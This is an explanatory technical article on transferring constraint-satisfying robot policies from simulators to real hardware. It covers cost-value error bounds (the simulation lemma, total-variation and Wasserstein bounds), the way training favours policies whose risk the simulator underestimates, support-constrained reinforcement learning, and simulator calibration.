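# Transferring safe policies from a simulator to a real system with different dynamics

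## The problem: a policy that is safe only in the simulator

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of training a controller in a computer simulation of a machine and then running it on the real machine. Roboticists train most walking robots this way, and they also use the approach for robot arms, drones and small race cars. The controller is called a policy, which is a rule that maps the state of the system to an action or to probabilities over actions. In safe transfer, the policy must also respect a safety limit on the real machine. A policy that stays within the limit in the simulator may still violate it on the real machine, because the simulator and the machine respond differently to the same action.

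Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained a policy for the TRON 1, a two-legged robot with point feet that weighs about 19 kg. Their simulator varied the robot's extra load from −1 to 3 kg and the ground's friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.2. They then tested the real robot with 15 kg mounted on its torso and, separately, on a plastic sheet coated with oil. Both conditions were outside the training range, and the policy failed every trial. Under the load, the robot sagged and stepped irregularly. After collecting about 30 minutes of real data in each condition, they retrained the policy once, and it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil.

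Dai and colleagues set no explicit safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) set one for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The team trained a policy across many simulated versions of the robot with randomly drawn physical parameters (domain randomization), then ran it ten times on the real one. The policy stayed within the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the robot. Its task performance dropped about as much as that of a policy that did stay within the limit, so the task score alone would not have revealed the violation.

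### The constrained problem

At each step the system is in a state $s$, which for a walking robot includes joint angles, speeds and the tilt of the body. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a$, such as a target position for each joint. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$. Each step also yields a reward $r(s,a)$ for progress on the task and a cost $c(s,a)$ for danger, say 1 if the robot hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$ gives a reward or cost $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, so later steps count for less.

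Adding up over time and averaging over chance and starting states gives the reward value $J$ and the cost value $C$ of a policy:

$$J_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximising the first while holding down the second:

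$$\max_{\pi}\; J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_p(\pi)\le d.$$

The number $d$ is the cost limit, the highest cost value at which a policy still counts as safe.

The simulator has dynamics $\hat p$, and the real system has dynamics $p^\star$. Training finds a policy with $C_{\hat p}(\pi)\le d$, but safety requires $C_{p^\star}(\pi)\le d$. Nobody can compute $C_{p^\star}$ from the simulator alone.

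Suppose the cost is 1 at every step where a joint exceeds its rated torque and 0 otherwise, and let $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that exceeds the rating at a steady 4% of steps has a cost value of 4, since the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to 100, so it is safe with $d=5$. If the real motors push the share to 6%, the cost value is 6 and the policy is unsafe, although an observer might see no difference in how the robot walks. Because $C$ is an average, the constraint also permits an occasional terrible run as long as the others make up for it. How much protection the constraint offers therefore depends on the choice of $c$ and $d$.

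*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) named this version of the transfer problem "constrained model misspecification". *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced an algorithm with worst-case guarantees for large and continuous state spaces. In 2025, As and colleagues studied the problem on physical robots.

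### Why train in a simulator at all

Policies are trained on the simulator's dynamics $\hat p$ because training on the real dynamics $p^\star$ is impractical. The algorithms that work best for legged robots need enormous numbers of steps. On a single graphics card, As and colleagues could simulate 200 million steps in under an hour. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026), policies act 50 times a second. At that rate, a single real robot would need about 46 days of continuous operation to take 200 million steps.

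A policy in training tries actions more or less at random, and early on most of them end in a fall. On hardware a fall may break the robot or hurt a bystander, but in simulation the policy can learn from it without doing any harm. The simulator is therefore also a safety measure, at least during training, but using it means that every estimate of danger comes from dynamics that are slightly wrong.

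### Why an error in the cost value matters more

The simulator's errors affect both the reward value $J$ and the cost value $C$, but only errors in $C$ can make the policy unsafe. If $J$ is wrong, the robot walks more slowly or less accurately than its designers expected, or they end up with a suboptimal policy. If the simulator overestimates $C$, the policy is too conservative, which also only reduces performance. If it underestimates $C$, the policy can exceed the cost limit.

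The sign of the error therefore matters, but common definitions discard it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines a policy's performance gap as the absolute difference between its simulated and real returns. This works for reward but not for cost. If the real cost is 2 lower than the simulated cost, the policy is more cautious than necessary, but if it is 2 higher, the policy may violate the safety constraint.

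As and colleagues construct a small example in which the two kinds of error come apart cleanly. From a starting state, an action leads either to a "busy" state, where every later step brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or to an "idle" state, where both are 0. The system then stays where it landed. Putting numbers into their construction, with $\gamma=0.9$:

| | Chance of "busy", simulator | Chance of "busy", real system | Reward value and cost value, simulator | Reward value and cost value, real system |
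|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| Action 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Let the cost limit be 4.95. Training in the simulator selects action 1, which has the higher reward value and just meets the limit. The simulator is wrong by only five percentage points throughout, but on the real system the cost value of action 1 exceeds the limit. Its reward value is higher than predicted by the same amount, which is harmless. Action 2 would have been safe on the real system.

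When more reward comes with more risk, maximising reward pushes the policy's simulated cost up to the limit $d$, leaving no margin for error. Training also favours policies whose cost the simulator underestimates, because they satisfy the constraint $C_{\hat p}(\pi)\le d$ more easily. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same effect for performance in general, where a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors. The cost error is therefore probably larger for the trained policy than for a policy picked at random. How large the error can get depends on the mismatch between the simulator and the real system, on $\gamma$ and on which states the policy visits.

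Reward and cost are separate only if the designers separate them. Dai and colleagues penalise tilting and unwanted contacts inside the reward, so a dangerous movement only lowers the score, and good walking elsewhere can offset the loss.

### What differs between the simulator and the real system

The real system can depart from the simulator in what happens after an action, and also in what the sensors show. The first is dynamics mismatch. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it as an average over the states and actions that occur on the real system,

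$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. They define a perception gap in the same way, with the distribution of sensor readings in place of the next state. Being an average, $G_{\text{dyn}}$ can be small while the simulator is badly wrong in the rare states just before a fall, and those may be the ones that decide the cost value.

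Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) write in *Crossing the Gap* that a policy should adapt when the dynamics change but behave the same when only the observations change. A robot should walk differently on a slippery floor, for example, but not because its camera image is darker. According to *Physical AI* (2026), overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slipping point to a difference in dynamics, which engineers can check by replaying the same commands in the simulator and on the hardware. A correct movement at the wrong place or time points to a difference in sensing.

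Valassakis and colleagues also report a stark failure caused by differences in dynamics. Their robot arm had to tilt a cardboard plate to slide an object to a target. A policy trained with fixed simulator parameters succeeded in every simulated run but dropped the object in every run on the real arm. They tracked the object with printed markers to keep sensor differences small, though they acknowledge that some noise and delay remained.

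For systems that walk or grip, friction and contact are likely causes of the difference between simulated and real dynamics. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot may stick, slip and lift within a single step. Simulators use point contacts and simplified friction laws instead, because the full physics would be too slow to compute.

Motors are another source of mismatch. Most simulators deliver the commanded torque instantly and in full, while a real motor lags and its gears have play. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) expresses the mismatch at a joint as the ratio of the real response to the simulated one. This ratio depends on how fast the joint moves, because errors in damping dominate slow movements and errors in inertia dominate fast ones. A joint model that fits gentle walking can therefore be wrong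 during a stumble. The battery adds to the mismatch because its voltage drops under heavy load, which lowers the maximum torque, and simulators rarely include a battery.

Delay can also make a transfer fail, because the robot has already moved by the time a correction arrives. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes most failed transfers in legged robots to motor behaviour and communication delay.

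Finally, a simulator may omit an effect. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a backflip policy for the Go1 that worked in a simulation that left out the extra inertia of the robot's extended legs. The real robot rotated too little and landed on its back. Omitted wear and heat are harder to handle because they change the real system after deployment, so a policy that stayed within the limit at first may exceed it weeks later.

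Engineers can fix a wrong number in the simulator by tuning it, but they cannot fix a missing effect this way. Tuning may fail even when the only problem is a wrong number. In a sim-to-sim test, where a second simulator stands in for the real system, Dai and colleagues set the ground friction to 0.25. A standard fitting procedure estimated it at 0.89 from recorded movements, and the policy trained on that estimate failed every segment of the walking test.

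*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this formulation to agents built on large pretrained models, with a software tool's response replacing the physical next state. The paper distinguishes gaps in observation, action, transition and reward, and sets no cost limit.

### What the engineers are allowed to see and do

Which methods are open depends less on the robot than on access to the real system.

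In the strictest case, engineers have no data from the real system, and the policy must be safe the first time it runs there. As and colleagues study this case, called zero-shot transfer. Engineers can sample as many simulated systems as they like, but any guarantee depends on an assumption about how much the real system differs from the simulated ones, and simulation alone cannot confirm that assumption.

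In the second situation, logs from the real system already exist. Even short logs can help. Dao and Fern used less than five minutes of recordings to correct a simulator and reduce the drift of a real walking robot. But logs cover only what the earlier policies did. Dai and colleagues fitted a model to data from one well-trained policy and used it to predict how a different policy would behave. The model predicted steady walking, but in the accurate simulator the robot collapsed at once under that policy. They got better predictions by using data from a varied pool of policies, which on the real robot meant deliberately running some that were not fully trained. Collecting informative data is itself risky, and they list safer collection as future work.

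In the third situation, the engineers are allowed to act on the real system and learn from the result. They can observe the real cost instead of inferring it, and they can correct a policy that drifts towards the limit. But each trial risks the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. Usually a baseline policy is already running safely, and the engineers must decide how far and how fast a candidate policy may depart from it.

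Engineers first calculate how wrong the cost value can be for a given dynamics mismatch. Where real data exist, they then measure the mismatch and correct either the simulator or the rewards, costs and value estimates they draw from it. They train the policy with a margin for the remaining error and test it before it takes control. If they have permission, they continue adapting it on the real system while keeping the cost under the limit. Finally, someone has to judge whether the trials were numerous and varied enough to support the claim that the policy is safe.

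## How an error in the dynamics becomes an error in the cost estimate

Engineers who know roughly how far the simulator's dynamics $\hat p$ are from the real dynamics $p^\star$ still need to know how the difference affects the cost value. The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, a study of how a learner can explore an unknown system efficiently. The lemma can be stated as an exact equation, which shows where the error comes from, or as an upper bound, which requires less knowledge of the real system but is often too loose to use.

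### The exact gap

For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $V^\star(s)$ be the expected discounted cost of a run that starts in state $s$ and follows the real dynamics. Let $X_k$ be the expected discounted cost of a run that uses the simulator's dynamics for the first $k$ steps and the real dynamics from then on. When $k=0$, the whole run is real, so $X_0=C_{p^\star}(\pi)$. As $k$ grows, discounting shrinks the cost contributed by the real steps to zero, so $X_k$ approaches $C_{\hat p}(\pi)$.

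The runs behind $X_k$ and $X_{k+1}$ differ in a single transition. Both reach a state $s_k$ through the simulator and take an action $a_k$. One then draws its next state from $p^\star$ and the other from $\hat p$, and both continue with the real dynamics. So

$$X_k-X_{k+1}=\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s_k,a_k)\big],$$

$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\star(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\star(s')\big].$$

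$\Delta$ is the change in expected future cost when the real next state replaces the simulated one. Adding up these differences over all $k$ cancels every term except the two ends:

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d_\pi}\big[\Delta(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\hat d_\pi$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state-action pair in the simulator. Because of the cancellation, As and colleagues call this the telescoping lemma. Jamieson, in a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, writes it as a matrix equation for systems with finitely many states:

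$$Q^\pi-\hat Q^\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P-\hat P)V^\pi.$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking a given action first and following $\pi$ afterwards, $P$ contains the transition probabilities, and hats mark simulator quantities. The inverse matrix sums discounted future visits, as $\hat d_\pi$ does above.

The equation shows that some mismatches are harmless. If a foot lands two centimetres from where the simulator puts it, but the new stance is equally safe, then $\Delta=0$. A much smaller error just before a fall can make $\Delta$ large. $\Delta$ also has a sign, so an overestimate of danger in one place can cancel an underestimate in another.

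Engineers can sample freely from $\hat d_\pi$ in the simulator, but $V^\star$ depends on the real system. Swapping the two systems gives an equally valid equation, with the simulator's cost value inside the average and the real system's visits outside it. Engineers can then compute the value, but they need real data for the visits. Both equations also require the real next-state probabilities, so engineers can't use either one to calculate the gap from simulation alone.

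### A robot that falls twice as often

Take a robot that falls with probability 0.01 per step in the simulator and 0.02 in reality. Arriving in the fallen state costs 1 and ends the run, and $\gamma=0.99$. If the robot falls with probability $f$ per step, its cost value while standing satisfies $C=\gamma\,[f+(1-f)\,C]$, which gives

$$C=\frac{\gamma f}{1-\gamma(1-f)}.$$

The cost value is 0.497 in the simulator and 0.664 in reality. With a cost limit of 0.6, the policy is safe only in the simulator.

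The lemma reproduces the gap between the real cost, 0.664, and the simulated cost, 0.497. The dynamics differ only while the robot is standing, when it is one percentage point more likely to fall at each step in the real system. The real cost value is 0.664 if the robot is still standing and 1 if it has fallen, so $\Delta=0.01\times(1-0.664)=0.00336$. In the simulator the robot spends 50.3% of its discounted time standing, and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. The gap is therefore $99\times0.503\times0.00336=0.167$.

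This calculation used the real cost value, which the engineers were trying to find, so in practice they have to replace it with something they know.

### The bound in total variation

The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the standing robot it is 0.01. If every step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then $V^\star$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and moving a fraction $D_{\text{TV}}$ of the probability can change the expected value by at most that fraction of the range. Putting this into the lemma gives

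$$\big|C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d_\pi}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(p^\star,\hat p)(s,a)\big].$$

The bound assumes that costs are bounded and that both systems start from the same distribution of states. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adds a term for different starting states and uses the result to relate the gap to the amount of real data a safety test needs.

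For the falling robot, the average distance is $0.503\times0.01=0.00503$ and it is multiplied by 9,900, so the bound is about 49.7. The true gap is 0.167, roughly 300 times smaller. The bound is too loose for the engineers to tell whether the policy meets the cost limit of 0.6.

Most of the excess comes from the assumed range of $V^\star$. The general bound allows for a cost of 1 at every step forever, a discounted total of 100, but this robot can fall only once per run, so its cost value never exceeds 1. Replacing $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with 1 lowers the bound to $99\times0.00503=0.497$. This is still three times the true gap, because the bound allows for a fall to raise the cost value from 0 to 1, when it actually rises from 0.664.

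Even with this improved bound, no policy could pass with the same one-point mismatch. A policy that never falls in the simulator spends all its time standing there, so the bound on the gap is $99\times0.01=0.99$. The engineers would have to reject it, even though its real cost value would be at most 0.497, safely under the limit.

### Why better mathematics does not help much

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is much of the reason the bound is so large. One $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because the simulator can be wrong at every step, and the other because each wrong step can change all the costs after it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the reward function are less severe than errors in the dynamics, and the same holds for the cost function. If the simulator had the right dynamics but recorded each step's cost wrongly by up to 0.01, the cost value at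 $\gamma=0.99$ would be off by at most 1. With a total variation distance of 0.01 in every state, the bound is 99, almost as large as the largest possible cost value of 100.

Some of that looseness was avoidable. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual proofs overcount. With a distance of 0.01 per step, those proofs in effect let the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which comes to 200% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the simulated and real distributions over states still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so at least $0.99^t$ remains after $t$ steps. For costs between 0 and 1 and a correct cost function, this gives

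$$\big|C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest total variation distance in any state. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 49.7 instead of 99. (It happens to equal the earlier figure for the falling robot, which used the average distance.)

Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound is possible from the same information, by constructing two two-state systems whose values differ by exactly this amount. In terms of costs, their example is a robot that never falls in the simulator, but in reality falls with probability 0.01 per step and then incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. Any bound based only on $\gamma$, $\delta$ and the range of costs has to hold for that robot too. A tighter bound must therefore use facts about the task, such as that a run ends after a fall.

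### The bound in Wasserstein distance

Total variation has another drawback for robots, whose states are mostly continuous. If the simulator predicts a joint angle of exactly 10.0 degrees and the real joint moves to exactly 10.1, the two distributions don't overlap and $D_{\text{TV}}=1$, the same as if the robot had fallen over. This makes the bound useless almost everywhere for a deterministic simulator.

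The Wasserstein distance $D_W$ takes account of how far apart the states are. It is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so the joint error counts as 0.1 degrees. For a single simulator, the bound that As and colleagues prove reads

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\le C_{\hat p}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d_\pi}\big[D_W(\hat p,p^\star)(s,a)\big].$$

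$L_C$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the cost value changes with the state: $|V^\star(s)-V^\star(s')|\le L_C\lVert s-s'\rVert$. The bound assumes that such a constant exists and that $D_W$ is finite. The first assumption is questionable for walking robots, because a difference of a few millimetres in foot placement can cause a fall. A constant may still exist, but it could be so large that the bound is no better than the total-variation bound.

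In the falling-robot example, if the standing and fallen states are one unit apart and the ended run is far enough from both, the smallest valid $L_C$ is 0.336, the difference between the real cost values 1 and 0.664. The bound then equals the true gap, 0.167. But the engineers can't calculate 0.336 without already knowing the real cost value 0.664. As and colleagues acknowledge that $L_C$ and $D_W$ are unknown without real data, and the training penalty they build on this bound uses an approximation from simulated data.

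These bounds are valid, and engineers can tighten them by shortening the effective horizon, reducing the dynamics mismatch in the states the policy visits, and using what they know about the worst possible outcome. I would not expect any of them alone to certify a walking robot as safe.

### Training makes the error larger

The lemma assumes a fixed policy, but training favours policies whose cost the simulator underestimates. This bias arises even if the simulator's errors average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all have a real cost of 0.7, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. About 23 of the candidates will then appear to meet a limit of 0.6. A search that keeps only policies that appear to meet the limit will return one of those 23, even though its real cost exceeds the limit.

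Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy rather than picking from a fixed list. In the terms of the lemma, this shifts $\hat d_\pi$ towards states where $\Delta$ is positive, so the average mismatch can grow while the simulator stays the same.

Making the simulator more accurate reduces the violation but may not eliminate it. As and colleagues prove this with the two-action example described earlier, in which more reward always comes with more cost. However small the mismatch $\varepsilon$ in the transition probabilities is, they can choose a cost limit that the trained policy exceeds by $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Randomizing the simulator does not help in this example, because every simulated version has the same bias.

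Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, give a starker example with five states. In the simulator, the shortest path to the goal runs through a state from which the real system cannot recover. The best policy in simulation takes that path and gets stuck on the real system, while a policy that takes a longer path reaches the goal in both systems.

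The example also shows that a measurement of the mismatch can be misleading. If engineers collected real data with the policy that goes the long way round, they would never see the faulty transition, and the simulator could match their data perfectly. Training in the simulator would then produce a new policy that uses the faulty transition. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this with an extra term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

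Yu and colleagues saw the same thing on hardware, using a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. They started from policies trained on human demonstrations and improved them in simulation without limiting how far they could move from the originals. For screwing in a lightbulb, the resulting policy succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs but only three of eight real ones. It twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. Another policy, trained to push a ball into a goal, learned to strike the table and trap the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's contact physics. Its success rate fell from 91.1% in simulation to 20% on the real robot.

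### Restricting the policy to actions learned from real data

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict training to actions that the original policy could already produce. The set of these actions is the policy's support, so the approach is called support-constrained reinforcement learning. The original policy, which they call the base policy, is a generative model that turns random noise and the current observation into an action, so different noise gives different actions. They freeze this model and train a small second policy in simulation to choose the noise. The combined policy can favour the base policy's faster or more precise actions, but it cannot produce new ones.

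A more common approach penalises the new policy for its distance from the original. Yu and colleagues argue that this forces a bad compromise, because a policy that stays close to a slow, clumsy original will also be somewhat slow and clumsy. When they varied the strength of such a penalty on a cube-pinching task, a weak penalty allowed a dangerous strategy and a strong one preserved the original policy's mistakes. The best setting reached 60% success on the real robot, compared with 30% for the original policy and 100% for their own method.

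Across eight tasks, the average success rates were:

| Method | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Training without a constraint | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy's actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Support constraint, choosing noise only | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Support constraint plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

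The simulated tests were generally harder, with more variation in object positions and physical parameters, so the simulated and real columns are not directly comparable, and comparing rows is more informative. Unconstrained training raised the simulated success rate by 60 percentage points but lowered the real one by 20. The full method also finished tasks in 36.8% fewer steps than the base policy. Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, so the individual success rates are rough, but the difference in the averages is large.

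The best version adds a small correction to each action, so it does not stay strictly within the support. The strict version did about 11 points worse on the real robot. Yu and colleagues justify the correction by assuming that actions close to the demonstrated ones are also possible in reality, which is plausible when the human operators stayed well clear of the robot's limits.

The method also depends on what the base policy has learned. Yu and colleagues tried to adapt two grasping policies to pick up a carrot. One had learned to grasp bottles and occasionally pinched them by the neck, and training raised its success rate on the carrot to 67%. The other, which had learned to grasp cups and never pinched anything, failed. The cube-pinching policy reached a 100% success rate after training when the demonstrations included misses and recoveries, compared with 40% when the same number of demonstrations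 showed only clean grasps.

This last result also has a drawback for safety. A base policy that has learned from drops and misses can also produce them, so they are inside the support. Yu and colleagues call a state-action pair "realizable" if some policy can reach it on the real system, which includes falls. Their method sets no cost limit, and its constraint excludes actions that are absent from the real robot's data, so it can still allow dangerous actions that the data includes.

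Their theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. It assumes that the simulator ranks realizable policies correctly by performance, and that no reweighting of the base policy's actions leads to an unrealizable pair. A correct ranking is enough to find the best policy, but checking a cost limit requires accurate cost values. For example, a simulator that halves every fall rate would correctly rank walking policies by how often they fall, but the robot with a simulated cost value of 0.497 and a real one of 0.664 would still appear to meet the cost limit.

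## Measuring the mismatch and correcting the simulator

Engineers need recordings of the real system to measure how far its dynamics differ from the simulator's. They run the real system under a controller they already trust, repeat the same movements in the simulator and compare the results. They then use the differences to correct the simulator. Most correction methods reduce the average error, but they don't limit how far the real cost value can exceed the simulated one.

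### Replaying real movements in the simulator

A recording is a list of transitions, each with a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. Engineers set the simulator to $s_t$, apply $a_t$ and compare the simulator's next state with the real one. If the simulator has adjustable physical parameters $\theta$, such as friction or motor delay, they search for the values that minimise the total squared error:

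$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_t\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat f_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat f_\theta(s,a)$ is the next state in the simulator. Fitting parameters in this way is a form of system identification.

For example, an action $a$ might move a simulated cart on a rail by $a$, but the real cart by only $0.5a$. The engineers don't know this factor, so they send the actions 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6 and measure movements of 0.11, −0.19 and 0.30. The best-fitting factor is the sum of action times movement divided by the sum of squared actions, $0.278/0.56\approx0.50$. With this factor, the simulator closely reproduces the recorded movements.

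A real robot's sensors rarely measure its full state, so engineers often can't set the simulator to every recorded state. Instead, they match only the starting state, play back the whole command sequence in the simulator and compare the simulated path with the real one. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a method for dexterous manipulation, sends sine-wave commands of several frequencies and amplitudes to the robot's joints. It then fits joint stiffness and damping by minimising the squared difference between real and simulated joint positions. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, tries batches of parameter values and moves towards the ones that fit best, so it needs the simulator's output but not its equations.

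*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted the simulator's friction, motor delay and armature (the inertia of a motor's spinning parts) using commands that swept through a wide range of speeds. With all three set to zero, the root-mean-square error in joint angle was about 7 degrees. Fitting reduced it to below 2 degrees, which was accurate enough to transfer tasks such as inserting a peg. Transfer also required aligning the controller software, because the simulator's default calculations can differ subtly from the real robot's.

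This average can hide rare but dangerous errors. A simulator that is exactly right at 99% of steps and wrong by 20 degrees at the other 1% also has a root-mean-square error of 2 degrees. *SimVLA* (2026) applies a stricter test to a robot arm, accepting a set of parameters only if the errors in hand position, hand rotation and joint angles all stay below their thresholds at every time step. This rules out occasional large errors, but only in the calibration movements.

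### When the data fit for the wrong reason

Different parameter values can fit the same recordings equally well. Suppose the cart's movement per unit of action is its motor strength divided by its mass, and both are 1 in the simulator. If the real cart moves only 0.5 per unit of action, its motor could have half the assumed strength, or the cart could have twice the assumed mass. These two corrections give different predictions once the cart carries a load of mass 1. The simulator with the weaker motor predicts a movement of $0.5/2=0.25$ per unit of action, and the one with the heavier cart predicts $1/(2+1)=1/3$.

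Well-chosen test movements can help separate such explanations. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) designs movements in which different physical parameters have distinguishable effects. It reports more accurate parameters and better policy transfer in simulated tests with two walking robots and a small drone. It also reports a better match to the real movements of a humanoid. *Vid2Sid* (2026) instead compares paired videos of the robot and the simulator. It uses a vision-language model (an AI model that processes images and text) to suggest causes for the differences, such as excessive joint damping.

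A fitted parameter may also compensate for an error elsewhere. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), the real torque controller ran 1,000 times a second, but the simulated physics advanced only 100 times a second. The paper acknowledges that this difference contributed to the mismatch that fitting the motor parameters was meant to remove. The fitted values may therefore partly compensate for the simulator's coarse time steps, in which case they could be wrong for movements much faster than the test movements.

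If the simulator leaves out an effect and has no parameter for it, engineers can train a neural network $h$ to predict the remaining error and use $\hat f(s,a)+h(s,a)$ as the corrected next state. No physical law constrains $h$ outside its training data, so its predictions may be unreliable there, while a correctly fitted mass or friction coefficient remains useful in new movements.

### States the safe controller never visits

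As in the five-state example, engineers can't detect an error in states that the data-collecting policy avoids. Suppose the last metre of the cart's rail is greasy and ends in a drop. A factor of 0.5 fits every recording from a safe controller, but a new policy that brakes later may slide off the end.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, express this problem as a coverage constant $\kappa$. For each state-action pair, take the share of discounted time the new policy spends there on the real system and divide it by the pair's share of the recordings. The constant $\kappa$ is an upper limit on this ratio. Their bound concerns reward values, but the same proof works for costs. In the notation used here, it reads

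$$\big|C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma L\kappa}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\text{data}}}\big[D_W(p^\star,\hat p)(s,a)\big],$$

where $d_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of recorded state-action pairs and $L$ limits how fast the simulated cost value changes with the state. This is the Wasserstein bound again, except that the average is now over the recordings.

If the new policy spends 5% of its time in a region that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, $\kappa$ is at least 50, so the bound multiplies the error measured on the recordings by at least 50. For the greasy metre of rail, which the recordings leave out, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound is uninformative. The engineers also can't calculate $\kappa$ in advance, since it depends on where the new policy goes on the real system.

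Correcting a simulator with real data can make a policy look safer than it is. In *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) warn that this may create "a false sense of confidence", because the simulator will still do poorly outside those data. Ng and Chen (2024), in *Dual Action Policy for Robust Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, also say that such methods depend heavily on which states and actions the data-collecting policy covers.

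### A bound that varies with the state

A single average error does not show where a controller needs a larger safety margin. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) instead use a bound that depends on the state and the action. They design controllers using a simple mathematical model and test them in a detailed simulator with random noise. The simulator stands in for the real system, so the bound covers the gap between the model and the simulator and does not extend to a physical robot.

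Let $m_i(s,a)$ be the $i$-th coordinate of the next state in the mathematical model, and $F_i(s,a,w)$ the same coordinate in the simulator, where $w$ is random noise. A simulation-gap function $g_i$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_w[F_i(s,a,w)]-m_i(s,a)\big|\le g_i(s,a).$$

To construct it, Sangeerth and colleagues choose a grid of states such that every possible state lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a grid point. At each grid point they run the simulator $n$ times for every available action, average the next states and compare the average with the model. They then fit a function $q_i(s,a)$, for example a polynomial, that stays at least $\delta_1$ above every measured gap while keeping its highest value as low as possible. The final bound adds a margin for the states between grid points:

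$$g_i(s,a)=q_i(s,a)+L_i\varepsilon+\delta_2.$$

The term $L_i\varepsilon$ requires the model, the averaged simulator and the fitted function to be Lipschitz, meaning that they must not change too quickly from one state to the next. $L_i$ is the sum of their maximum rates of change. Sangeerth and colleagues consider the assumption unrestrictive because engineers can estimate these rates from data. That seems optimistic for robots that make contact with things, as it does for the Lipschitz constant for the cost value, and an estimate from grid points may miss an abrupt change.

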